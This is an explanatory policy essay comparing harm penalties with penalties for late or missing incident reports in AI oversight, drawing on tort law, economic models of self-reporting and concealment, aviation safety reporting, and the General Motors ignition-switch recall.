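# Penalizing non-cooperation with investigators instead of harms in AI oversight

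## Harm penalties and process penalties: what each requires a regulator to prove

When a product hurts people, a government can punish the company behind it for the harm itself or for how the company dealt with the authorities. A *harm penalty* is a fine, a damages award or a criminal conviction that requires proof that the company's conduct caused an injury or a loss. In many industries, the law also obliges companies to notify a regulator of accidents, report the changes they make to correct a fault, keep records and answer investigators. Each of these is a *process duty*, which a company can breach without hurting anybody, and the sanction for the breach is a *process penalty*. Car makers, drug companies and banks have long been subject to both kinds of penalty. The choice between them matters more than usual for companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), because it is hard to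 prove that an AI system caused a particular injury.

A hypothetical case illustrates the difference. A developer sells a pharmacy chain an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to process repeat prescriptions. On March 3 the agent merges the files of two customers with similar names and orders a double dose of a blood thinner for one of them. A pharmacist, who has to approve each order, approves this one along with sixty others. The customer, who has also been taking aspirin against his doctor's advice, ends up in the hospital with internal bleeding. On March 5 an engineer at the developer finds the fault in the logs and writes a note about it. On March 9 the developer changes the agent so that it no longer merges files. The law requires the developer to notify the regulator within 15 days of learning of such an accident. Its notice arrives on April 20 and omits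 the March 9 change.

| Sanction | What the regulator must prove | Evidence in the pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm penalty | Breach: the developer took less care than the law required | What a careful developer would have tested before release |
| Harm penalty | Causation: the breach led to the injury | That the customer would not have bled but for the fault, and that neither the pharmacist's approval nor the aspirin breaks the chain |
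| Harm penalty | Damage: somebody suffered an injury or loss | Hospital records |
| Process penalty | A duty to report this kind of accident | The text of the statute |
| Process penalty | A date on which the company knew | The engineer's note of March 5 |
| Process penalty | A missed deadline | The notice that arrived on April 20, a month late |

The harm penalty takes its elements from tort, the body of law under which injured people sue for compensation. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, lists four: duty, breach, causation and damages. Duty is seldom hard to prove when someone is physically hurt, since everyone owes others reasonable care, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. Breach is harder to prove because, as Haykel (2025) points out in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a court has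 no baseline for reasonable care without clear standards for building AI agents. A legislature can remove the need to prove breach by making liability strict, so that a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, but the regulator must still prove causation.

### Why causation is hard to prove for AI

Several companies usually contribute to what an AI system does. In Hilbert's example, one company supplies training data, another trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. When a user then does something and harm follows, each can blame the others. Assigning blame is even harder with agents, because a deployer may assemble one from parts that different firms made. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that the harm can then arise from how the components interact, in which case no single maker's contribution stands out.

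The user's conduct gives the developer another defense. Courts treat some later acts as a *superseding cause*, which breaks the causal chain between the original fault and the injury. The developer in the invented case would say that the pharmacist's approval was such an act. *Operational Agency* (2026) offers a partial answer. It argues that if the developer's design keeps users from seeing what an agent's sub-agents are doing, a user's failure to step in is a foreseeable result of that design and cannot break the chain. That argument is harder to make here, because the pharmacist had the order on the screen. Rules on shared fault can also defeat a claim for damages. By Haykel's count, four US states and the District of Columbia award nothing to a plaintiff who bears even one percent of the fault. Alabama is one of them, so the claim could fail there if the aspirin counts as the plaintiff's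 fault. Another 33 states bar recovery once the plaintiff's share reaches 50 or 51 percent.

How juries would divide the blame is uncertain. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants gave the developer a strong causal role, which significantly reduced what they attributed to the user. That should help a regulator. But in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors put part of the fault on the AI system itself in 39.6 percent of the valid answers about a leaked manuscript and 9.5 percent of those about a weight-loss plan. Software cannot pay a fine, so nobody pays its share unless the law assigns that share to a company.

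Investigators may also be unable to reproduce the fault. A language model typically draws its words from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce different answers. Hilbert compares such a model to a die with astronomically many sides, whose maker chose the odds but not any particular throw. The developer may also have changed the system by the time investigators arrive, as the hypothetical developer did within a week. Even with the original system, investigators can rarely trace a bad answer to one parameter or design decision. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues more generally that the law's premise of linear causation does not fit opaque systems that keep adapting and are built and run by long chains of firms.

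When the cause of a harm is uncertain, civil courts commonly ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused it. The legal economist Steven Shavell (1983) warned in *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability* that this threshold can distort behavior. Suppose an AI agent is at fault for 40 percent of the overdoses at a pharmacy, human error causes the rest, and nobody can tell which caused any particular overdose. Under a strict 50 percent test, the developer pays for none of them.

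The developer holds most of the evidence that does exist, and the victim may not know to ask for it. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that when a criminal uses an AI tool to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, made the same point about hiring and lending in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), writing that proof, "or even recognition," of an AI system's role can be hard to come by. Hilbert and Haykel both favor a rebuttable presumption, which would make the developer disprove its fault once the victim has shown certain facts.

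Some dangerous events injure nobody. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. If an administrator happened to stop the worm at the first machine, the company would have been just as careless, but there would be almost no damage to sue over.

Harm penalties against AI companies are still possible. Hilbert thinks existing law can handle most cases by tracing who made which design decision, and courts have started to do so. Haykel notes that in August 2025 a US jury for the first time held a car maker, Tesla, liable for a crash involving its automated driving system. The driver's failure to supervise the car was still an important issue. The verdict came six years after the 2019 crash, and AI products change so quickly that one will often be off the market by the time a court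 rules on it.

### The four process duties

Four duties recur across industries, and the invented developer has already breached two of them.

- Notify on time. The breach is *late notification*: telling the authority about an incident or defect after the legal deadline or, where the law sets no deadline, long after discovery.
- Report fixes. The breach is an *unreported fix*, a change that corrects a safety fault and that the company does not disclose to the regulator or to users of the earlier version. The change of March 9 is one. A pharmacy still running the old version would not know that it needed replacing.
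- Keep records. For an AI developer these include logs of what the system did, which version was running and what tests came before release.
- Answer truthfully. An authority can send a *request for information*, a formal demand for documents or answers, with penalties for refusing or misleading.

To penalize a process violation, a regulator does not have to prove what caused an injury. But a reporting duty can bring the causation problem back, because it needs a trigger and lawmakers often define that trigger by harm. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of a *serious incident*, which it defines by listed kinds of harm, while California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, uses a narrower term, *critical safety incident*. The more a trigger depends on injury, the more room a company has to say it did not report because it did not believe its system was the cause. A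 trigger that describes an event, such as a system acting outside its permissions, avoids this problem but produces many more reports of minor incidents.

The other weak point is proving when the company knew. The developer's lawyers might say that one engineer's note on March 5 was only a suspicion, and that the company did not know until its safety committee met in April. A statute can count time from when the company should have known, but then the parties are back to arguing about what a careful company would have noticed.

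Legislatures can make reporting breaches strict, so that the regulator has to prove only the deadline and the date of the notice, not why it was late. *Obstruction* means deliberately impeding an investigation by lying, or by destroying or withholding evidence, and it is usually a crime that requires proof of intent. If a developer's servers automatically delete the March logs after 30 days and the law requires keeping them for a year, the company has breached its duty to keep records, regardless of intent. If a manager deletes the same logs the day after a request for information arrives, so that investigators will not see them, that is obstruction, and a prosecutor must prove the purpose from messages, witnesses or timing. Proving what a manager intended can be as laborious as proving what a model did, so process penalties are easier to prove only for strict breaches.

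### Rules on safe conduct, and Shavell's comparison

As a third option, governments can set rules on safe conduct and enforce them before anyone gets hurt, through licenses, compulsory testing or inspections. The standard comparison of such rules with liability is Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984). Shavell argued that the choice between them depends on four factors: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do, how likely it is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability has the advantage where companies know their own risks best, because it lets them choose their precautions. If a company could not pay, or would probably never be sued, the threat of damages is too weak and regulation works better. Shavell concluded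 that actual law was broadly sensible in using liability for the typical tort and substantial direct regulation for hazards to health and the environment.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) compares the two methods formally. A company spends x on care, an accident then has probability p(x), and it does harm h. Society does best when the company minimizes x + p(x)h. Under liability the company minimizes x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where q is the chance of a lawsuit after an accident and y is the company's assets. If one victim in five can trace the injury to the AI system, q is at most 0.2, and the company plans as if each injury did at most a fifth of its actual harm. Regulation does not depend on q or y, but an official who cannot observe each company's h has to set one standard suited to the average, which is too strict for the safest companies and too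 lax for the most dangerous. In the model, using both methods is generally best, but when q or y is low enough, liability adds nothing and regulation should be used alone.

AI does badly on both sides of this comparison. The causation problem lowers q, the largest imaginable harms exceed any company's assets, and officials know far less than the companies they would regulate. Process duties can help on both sides. Victims and prosecutors can use a prompt report to work out where to look, which raises q; NTIA expected disclosure to help injured people understand causal connections. Officials can also use incident reports to identify companies with above-average risk. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) draws this lesson from cybersecurity, where most organizations had no duty to report attacks for two decades, so insurers who might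 have rewarded good security never had the data to measure it.

Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, compares enforcement costs using the example of restaurant sprinklers. If checking for a sprinkler system costs $500 and a restaurant with sprinklers has a one percent risk of fire, an inspector who visits every restaurant spends $500 on each, while a court that checks only after a fire spends an average of $5 per restaurant. A duty to report incidents saves some of the same money, because the authority starts from an event. It loses part of that advantage when companies stay silent, because someone has to find them. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, make observable compliance the first test of whether a rule is enforceable, and add that certainty of punishment deters far more than severity. A late notice is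 evidence of the violation once it arrives, but a fix that nobody mentions may stay hidden until a former employee talks.

Process penalties can also substitute for the other approaches where a legislature has declined to adopt them. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which focused on liability for harm, and a year later signed SB 53, which focuses on reporting. Schwarcz and Wolff think the change was wise. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should come first because it addresses the core policy problem directly. His argument is stronger on this point, because a company can comply fully with a reporting law while continuing to cause accidents, as long as it reports each one on time.

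### Settlements and caps

Many enforcement cases end without a court deciding whether the authority proved its case. In a *consent order*, a company settles by accepting a regulator's penalty and conditions. In a *deferred prosecution agreement*, prosecutors file a criminal charge and later drop it if the company meets set terms, such as paying a fine and changing how it operates. Authorities may also grant *cooperation credit*, which reduces or waives the penalty for a company that reports itself and helps the investigation. A large settlement is therefore weak evidence of what the authority could have proved at trial.

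A *penalty cap* is the legal maximum for a fine, which a statute may set per violation, per day or as a share of turnover. A daily cap lets the penalty grow for as long as the company stays silent, but under a per-violation cap, a month's delay can cost the company no more than a day's. Schwarcz and Wolff describe SB 53 as limiting financial penalties to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. In the billion-dollar case, the fine would be at most a thousandth of the damage. Whether that is enough to make a company report the incident depends on how likely the authorities are to find out anyway.

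## When a penalty for not reporting makes a company report

A company that finds a dangerous fault in its product can compare the cost of reporting the fault with the cost of hiding it. Let R be the cost of reporting, including repairs, lost sales and any fines and claims that follow from the admission. If the company hides the fault, the authorities discover it with probability p. They can then collect the harm penalty H only if they prove causation, which they do with probability q. (In Shavell's model, q was the chance of a lawsuit.) They also collect a process penalty C for the failure to report, whether or not they can prove causation.

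Discovery therefore costs the company qH + C on average. Since discovery is not certain, hiding the fault has an expected cost of p(qH + C). A company that minimizes its expected costs reports when

R < p(qH + C).

Dividing both sides by p and subtracting qH gives the process penalty that the law needs:

C > R/p − qH.

Suppose R is $100 million, H is $300 million, p is 0.25 and q is one third. R/p is then $400 million and qH is $100 million, so the company reports only if C exceeds $300 million. If the authorities were certain to prove causation, C would have to exceed only $100 million. In this example, the difficulty of proving causation triples the process penalty needed to make the company report.

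| Chance of discovery (p) | Chance of proving causation (q) | Process penalty needed (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/3 | More than $300 million |
| 0.25 | 1 | More than $100 million |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | More than about $67 million |
| 0.6 | 1 | None, because the harm penalty is enough |

Better detection helps even more than better proof. If whistleblowers raised p to 0.6, the required penalty would fall from $300 million to about $67 million.

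If C is capped too low, hiding the fault remains cheaper than reporting it. With a limit of $1 million, as in California's SB 53, hiding it has an expected cost of 0.25 × $101 million, or about $25 million, while reporting it costs $100 million. The chance of detection, p, would have to exceed 99 percent before reporting became cheaper.

The model leaves out several things. A small developer may be unable to pay H or C, and the manager who decides to keep quiet may have changed jobs before anybody finds out. Customers may leave a company they catch hiding a fault, which effectively adds to C. Delay can also raise H as injuries accumulate, or lower q as logs expire. The model also assumes that the authorities can always prove the failure to report, but they may have trouble showing when the company knew. Finally, it assumes that p is fixed and that the company knows about the fault. Economists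 and legal scholars have found serious problems with both assumptions.

### Discounts for companies that report

A legislature that cannot raise C can try to lower R. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) analyzed this option for offenders in general. In their model, an offender pays a fine r if he confesses and a larger fine s if the authorities catch him, so he confesses when r is no more than ps. This is the condition above, with r in place of R and s in place of qH + C. If the authorities set r equal to ps, offenders expect to pay the same amount as they would without self-reporting, so just as many people offend. The authorities save the money they would have spent examining those who confess. Offenders who dislike risk also gain, because they pay a certain amount instead of risking a larger fine.

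With C capped at $1 million, the matching r in the example is about $25 million. The authorities may be unable to bring R down that far. In the model r is only a fine, which they can set as they like, but a company that admits a fault also has to repair it and may lose customers. If repairs and lost sales come to $60 million, the company will not report even if the government waives every fine. A discount also gives the company little reason to prevent the fault, since it expects to lose about $25 million whether it reports or not. A process penalty above $300 million would make the same fault cost it $100 million.

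Discounts for confessing are more useful when proof is unreliable. If investigators wrongly clear some of the guilty, the expected fine for staying silent falls, so the fine for confessing has to fall too. But each confession also saves the authorities more work, because they would otherwise have to examine more people to deter as much wrongdoing. Kaplow and Shavell also argued that the discount should be large when the authorities have little evidence and small once they have a lot. On that reasoning, a company that reports before anybody complains should pay far less than one that reports after receiving a request for information. They thought the discounts on offer were often too small to encourage reports. Cooperation credit from financial regulators is a discount of this kind.

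Processing reports also costs money, and Kaplow and Shavell found that it may not be worth asking for reports of minor harms. This is a reason not to pass an AI law that requires a report whenever a system exceeds its permissions, even if the result is trivial.

Early reports can also limit the damage. In *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, Innes (1999) pointed out that polluters who do not report clean up only when the authorities catch them. *Self-Policing and Optimal Law Enforcement When Violator Remediation is Valuable* (Innes 1999) proposed fines that depend on what a company spent on remedies before anyone detected the violation. Software complicates this argument, because a developer can often repair its own servers without anybody noticing. A discount on the fine for early repair should therefore also depend on whether the developer warned customers who still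 run the old version, which the developer in the pharmacy case failed to do.

### Spending money to stay hidden

A company can spend money to lower p. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, shows that when offenders can spend money to avoid detection, the highest possible fine is not always the best one. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, illustrates the reason with a fine of $100,000. Cutting the chance of getting caught by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to the offender, or $2,000 if the fine doubles.

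A larger process penalty also gives the company more reason to lower p. In the example, cutting p by one percentage point lowers the company's expected cost by about $1 million when C is $1 million, and by $4 million when C is $300 million. Suppose the company can cut p from 0.25 to 0.1 by spending $20 million on lawyers, tighter control of documents and generous severance deals. At a C of $300 million, hiding the fault then has an expected cost of $20 million plus 0.1 × $400 million, or $60 million, well below the $100 million cost of reporting. The legislature would have to raise C above $700 million to make the company report.

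Sanchirico thinks penalties for covering up are inefficient because they give the offender a reason to cover up the cover-up. Penalizing that second layer encourages a third, and so on. To deter every layer, the law would have to punish each more severely than the last, and no court could reliably tell them apart. He would keep penalties for obstruction but put more effort into making concealment less effective. For example, shredding documents achieves less if employees have reason to keep secret copies, which they can later trade for leniency. In the reporting condition, such measures raise p without raising C.

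Sanchirico's objection is weaker against a penalty high enough to make companies report. A company that reports a fault no longer has to hide it, and he notes that encouraging disclosure also discourages concealment. The worst choice may be a moderate penalty, large enough to justify spending on lawyers and on destroying evidence but too small to make reporting cheaper.

Much of this spending is also legal. Arthur Andersen, auditor of the energy company Enron, was convicted of obstruction after it destroyed documents, and the case went to the US Supreme Court. An association of defense lawyers told the court that a lawyer's traditional role includes protecting clients by "deflecting potential government investigations". The court overturned the conviction because the jury instructions were too broad. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* finds that when the law cannot punish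 some forms of avoidance, such as never creating incriminating evidence, punishing other forms does not necessarily improve deterrence.

A duty to keep records closes part of this gap, because a developer that must log what its agent did breaches the duty if it has no log. The duty helps less with what employees know, because they can avoid writing it down. In the pharmacy case, a more cautious engineer would have telephoned instead of writing a note.

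### Companies that would rather not know

If the law penalizes only known faults, a company can avoid C by not looking for them. Assume that the company in the example is equally likely to be caught whether or not it knows about the fault. If it never looks, its expected cost is pqH, or $25 million. If C is capped at $1 million, learning of the fault adds only $250,000 to that, because the company can still hide it. If C is above $300 million, a company that learns of the fault will report it, at a cost of $100 million. A penalty high enough to make the company report therefore also makes learning of the fault $75 million more expensive than never looking.

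In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Arlen (1994) argued that a company liable for every crime its employees commit may monitor them less, because monitoring makes the authorities more likely to discover the crimes and punish the company.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) describe a similar problem in *Environmental Self-Auditing*. A costly internal review at the Coors Brewing Company in Colorado found that beer spilled during brewing was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the results, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have discovered on its own.

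Pfaff and Sanchirico show why ordinary fines discourage such reviews. In one of their examples, the regulator detects a harm 30 percent of the time if the company has audited itself, because an audit leaves documents, and 15 percent of the time if it has not. Suppose the harm is $90 million, a repair costs $60 million, and the fine is $300 million. A company that knows about the problem will fix it, because its expected fine is 30 percent of $300 million, or $90 million, which is more than the repair. But a company that has not looked expects to pay 15 percent, or $45 million, which is less than the repair. So it does better not to look, even though the repair would prevent $30 million more harm than it costs.

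Their basic remedy is a higher fine for companies that did not look. At $600 million, the expected fine without an audit is also $90 million, so a company no longer gains by not looking. A regulator can seldom see how hard a company looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest signs that it can observe. It could lower the fine when it found the violation through the company's own audit documents or when the company came forward, although they warn that a company might disclose moderate violations to draw attention away from serious ones. A rule they call *inverse negligence* adds a fine when the regulator finds a harm that the company would have chosen to fix had it known. This rule punishes ignorance, whereas criminal law usually treats knowledge as making an offense worse.

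Inverse negligence resembles a "should have known" standard, which applies C to a company that did not look for problems but reopens the argument about what a careful company would have noticed. A regulator can avoid some of that argument by specifying how companies must look. An AI developer, for example, might have to keep logs for a set period, repeat certain tests after every update and review user complaints. An inspector can check whether the developer did these things, but not as easily whether it did them well, and a developer could pass every required test and still miss a fault that nobody thought to test for.

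In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) favor combining duties of this kind with liability for the underlying wrong. They would set high penalties and reduce them, but never to zero, for companies that monitor and report. A company that met all its duties would still owe the harm divided by the probability of detection. If it owed nothing, it would not bear the full cost of its business and would produce too much of a harmful product. For AI, though, collecting that remaining penalty would often require proving causation, the same problem that makes harm penalties hard to collect.

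### Honest mistakes and the aviation waiver

Penalties can also deter people who would have reported voluntarily. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It found that few systems try both to learn from accidents and to hold companies responsible for them, because the two aims tend to require opposite rules. A voluntary system receives few reports if reporters expect a fine. In a survey the paper cites, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of lawsuits.

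The best-known answer to this problem is American aviation's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Since 1975 it has collected more than two million reports from people who work in aviation. The reports do not go directly to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and anybody else can report to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions.

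The FAA also waives the sanction for a pilot who reported a violation in time, though it can still find that he broke the rules if it learns of the violation by another route. The main conditions, according to the law firm Shackelford's note *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, are that the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime or an accident. The pilot has 10 days from the violation to file, according to Angle of Attack's flight-training guide *FAR Decoded*, which advises filing even when in doubt.

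The waiver brings R in the reporting condition close to zero, so even a small chance of discovery makes reporting worthwhile. The deadline gives pilots a reason to report quickly, because they face the full sanction again if they miss it.

Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA, even though aviation is often called a no-blame system. Companies that want to admit violations can use a separate program, but the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) excludes those whom the law already requires to report failures, malfunctions and defects. According to AIN's *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2023), inspectors consider whether the violation was inadvertent and whether the company immediately took satisfactory action. In the longer 2025 version of their paper, Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programs for different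 groups of workers. Leniency in aviation is mostly for honest mistakes that the authorities might otherwise never have heard about.

Copying the system has proved difficult. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar program, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined, and some of them withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part. Developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details about their models. Some of the FAA's programs also depend on labor unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. And because the same model may be used in hospitals, banks and schools, no single community of professionals sees most of its failures.

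The evidence for mandatory reporting is better, at least in cybersecurity. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari (2023), who found that laws requiring companies to notify state attorneys general of data breaches reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1 percent. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that began requiring reports in those cases.

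Vague duties encourage the same behavior. When the US car safety regulator was unclear about which documents on defects it wanted, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled cars for the faults it had disputed. Wei and Heim suggest that a law could require developers to give early notice of severe AI incidents and let them amend the notice as they investigate. A developer could then no longer justify months of silence by saying it had only a suspicion.

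However, a duty to report only severe harm would not cover most incidents. In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than one percent caused major harm. Wei and Heim describe a consensus in the literature that people who report their own near misses should not be punished for them. They suggest that AI employees, users and outside researchers could also report near misses, and an agency that cannot fine anyone might be the best recipient. Severe incidents could go to a regulator under a separate, mandatory system. Wei and Heim did not weigh the advantages and disadvantages of such a scheme for AI, and splitting it between agencies could lead to duplicate requirements. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have imposed at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another.

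## General Motors ignition switches: a late recall and an unreported part change

In February 2014, General Motors (GM) told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, about an ignition switch that could shut off a moving car and disable its airbags. Some GM staff had known of the danger since spring 2012. An engineer had corrected the switch for new cars in 2006, but the new part kept the old part's number, which misled GM's investigators for years. The company later paid separate sums for notifying late, for concealing the defect and for the deaths and injuries, so the case allows a fairly direct comparison of process penalties with payments for harm.

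### The switch and its redesign

When GM settled with prosecutors in 2015, it admitted the main facts in a statement attached to the Justice Department's *Verified Complaint* (2015). GM's specification required at least 15 newton-centimeters of torque to turn the key from "Run" to "Accessory". A spring-loaded plunger inside the switch supplied the resistance. In the supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002, early versions of the switch repeatedly failed to meet the specification. The engineer in charge, who wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell", told the supplier to carry on. GM put the switch into the Saturn Ion, which went on sale in 2002, and then into the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars. A bump from the driver's knee could turn the key far enough to stop the engine. The driver then lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbag control module also lost power.

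Customers, journalists and GM's own test drivers soon reported stalls. GM engineers opened an inquiry in November 2004 and closed it four months later without finding a remedy that made "an acceptable business case". They also turned down a change to the head of the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. They did not consider stalling a safety problem, partly because they did not realize that it disabled the airbags. Other GM employees had understood since 2001 that a loss of power would do this. In 2005 GM sent dealers a bulletin recommending an insert for the key. A senior manager kept the word "stall" out of the bulletin to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. Only about 430 customers received the insert over the next nine years.

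In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorized a replacement with a longer plunger. He ordered that the part number stay the same, contrary to GM's normal practice, so nobody could tell the old switch from the new one without taking it apart. New cars had the better switch from around the end of that year, but GM did nothing about the cars already on the road.

### How the part number misled investigators

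By then people had died in crashes in which the airbags failed to deploy. One was a 16-year-old in Maryland, in July 2005, whose Cobalt had recorded that its ignition was in the Accessory position. Another crash killed two teenagers in Wisconsin in October 2006. In early 2007, a police officer and a team at Indiana University each suggested in reports on that crash that the key's position had disabled the airbags. GM's investigators did not make the connection for another five years. They had even less data from the Ion, because its module could not record anything after losing power.

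NHTSA asked GM about airbag complaints in the spring of 2007, and a GM engineer began tracking the crashes. By August 2011 he had noticed that the failures occurred in Cobalts from model years 2005 to 2007 but apparently not in later ones. This pattern suggested that a part had changed, but the ignition switch had the same part number in every year. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to find out why the recall took so long, told a Senate subcommittee that the unchanged number confused investigators for years, because a switch that was the same in all the cars could not explain why their accident records differed (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014).

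In March 2012, the investigators were still looking for an electrical fault when a group of them visited a salvage yard. One engineer noticed how easily the key turned in a 2006 Cobalt, and a colleague went to a bait shop for scales for weighing fish so they could measure the force. They returned in May with better equipment and found that most cars from model years 2003 to 2007 fell below the specification, while cars built after some point in 2006 met it. The lead investigator had asked the engineer responsible for the redesign what might explain such a difference, and the engineer had denied making any relevant change.

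GM could have recalled the older cars at that point, since it knew that their switches were weak and that a weak switch could disable the airbags. But some managers first wanted an affordable remedy, enough spare parts and a complete explanation for NHTSA of why the later cars were different. That explanation was hard to find because the redesigned switch had kept the old part number. In October 2012, GM officials assured NHTSA that the company handled recalls promptly, but meetings about the switches continued at long intervals into 2013.

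A lawsuit over a woman's death in a Cobalt in Georgia in 2010 finally exposed the change. In April 2013, the plaintiffs' lawyer confronted the engineer with X-ray photographs of switches from two model years. The plunger in the older one was much shorter. The engineer again denied knowing of a change, but the next day he took two switches apart and saw the difference. GM hired an expert, waited for his conclusions and settled the suit for $5 million in August. It obtained the supplier's record of the redesign in October and notified NHTSA on February 7, 2014. In June 2013, about two months after the engineer compared the switches, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec in a 2007 Cobalt whose airbag did not open.

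The part number explains the confusion before 2012 better than the delay afterwards. GM could have recalled the older cars without knowing why the newer ones were safe, and some of its staff did know from April 2013. Valukas was also not a neutral witness, since GM had commissioned his report and his law firm represented the company in the criminal case. In its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the Center for Auto Safety accused him of damage control for treating the fault as only an airbag problem, when stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls. If the group is right, GM had a defect to report by 2005, whatever it later did with the part number. GM's own conduct supports this view, since in March 2010 it recalled Cobalts for an unrelated fault that caused only a loss of power steering.

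The shared number probably also made the recall larger. Mechanics had repaired cars from model years 2008 and later with spare switches, some of which were the old type. In March 2014, GM therefore added 823,788 vehicles to the recall, more than a third of the final total of about 2.19 million. An AI developer could cause a similar problem by correcting a model without changing its version number, because customers and investigators would not know whether the original or the corrected model had produced a given answer.

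### The duty to report

US law requires a car maker to tell NHTSA about a safety defect within five working days of learning of the defect and deciding in good faith that it concerns safety. A company can therefore delay the deadline by delaying the decision. At GM, a committee of three vice presidents made that decision. They voted for the recall on Friday, January 31, 2014, and GM notified NHTSA five working days later, on February 7. Prosecutors instead counted from the spring of 2012, when GM staff knew that the switch could disable airbags, and concluded that the notice was about 20 months late. GM admitted in its settlements that it had missed the deadline, so no court had to choose between the two dates.

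NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), GM's settlement with the regulator, addressed this weakness. GM agreed not to delay meetings about recalls even if it had not yet found a defect's precise cause or a remedy. Most of the order's other terms lasted three years, but this commitment has no end date.

The TREAD Act, which Congress passed in 2000 after a series of deadly tire failures, added a requirement that car makers regularly send NHTSA early-warning reports, whether or not they think their vehicles are defective. These reports include claims that their vehicles killed or injured somebody. By the Center for Auto Safety's count, GM reported 2,004 such claims for the recalled models through 2013. In a letter to Valukas, the Center (2014) argued that the reports had revealed deaths and injuries from the switch as early as 2004.

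That is easier to see in hindsight. The 2,004 claims were for all deaths and injuries in those models, not just those involving the switch. NHTSA could see from the reports that there were many airbag failures, and it asked GM about them in 2007, but it could not learn from the reports that the plunger was too short. The redesign would have been a much better clue, but neither duty clearly covered it, because it was not an injury claim and GM had not decided that the old switch was unsafe. The authorities later penalized GM for its silence from 2012 onward, but not for the part number.

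### What GM paid, and what the authorities had to prove

| Payment | Amount | What had to be proved |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA civil penalty, May 2014 | $35 million | GM knew of a safety defect and missed the five-day deadline |
| NHTSA daily fine, from April 2014 | $7,000 a day | GM missed the deadline for answering NHTSA's questions |
| Settlement with prosecutors, September 2015 | $900 million | At a trial: GM knowingly concealed the defect from NHTSA and defrauded car buyers |
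| Compensation fund, 2014–2015 | $594.5 million offered | The switch was the likely cause of a death or injury, without engineering proof |

The $35 million was a process penalty, and NHTSA could collect it without connecting the switch to a single crash. The Department of Transportation's *General Motors agrees to pay maximum $35 million penalty* called it the highest civil penalty ever to result from such an investigation. It was still small for a company of GM's size. The law allowed $7,000 for each violation and counted every car separately, which comes to more than $15 billion for 2.19 million cars. But it capped the penalty for a related series of violations at $35 million, or about $16 a car. If a recall cost more than that, a company that feared only this penalty would rather hide the fault, even if it was certain to get caught.

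The daily fine was even weaker, because $7,000 a day gives a large company little reason to hurry. On March 4, 2014, NHTSA sent GM more than a hundred questions, and GM failed to answer all of them by April 3. The fine was to run until GM handed over Valukas's report, due by June 30, so it could total at most $616,000 by then. GM complied in June, according to The Truth About Cars' *Feinberg* (2014).

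Prosecutors obtained about 26 times as much money from GM as NHTSA did, but they could not charge the company just for reporting late, because Congress had set no criminal penalty for missing the five-day deadline. They charged it with a scheme to conceal the defect from NHTSA and with wire fraud, both of which required proof of intent. GM staff had kept the matter outside the normal recall process while telling NHTSA how well that process worked, which was useful evidence of intent. For the fraud charge, prosecutors pointed to used cars that GM dealers sold with the faulty switch, even though GM had certified the cars, including their ignition systems, as safe.

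The $900 million is better understood as the price GM was willing to pay to avoid a conviction than as the proceeds of the fraud, which is what it formally was. Only about 800 people had bought the cars at issue, so the payment came to more than $1 million per buyer, and a court might well have rejected that figure.

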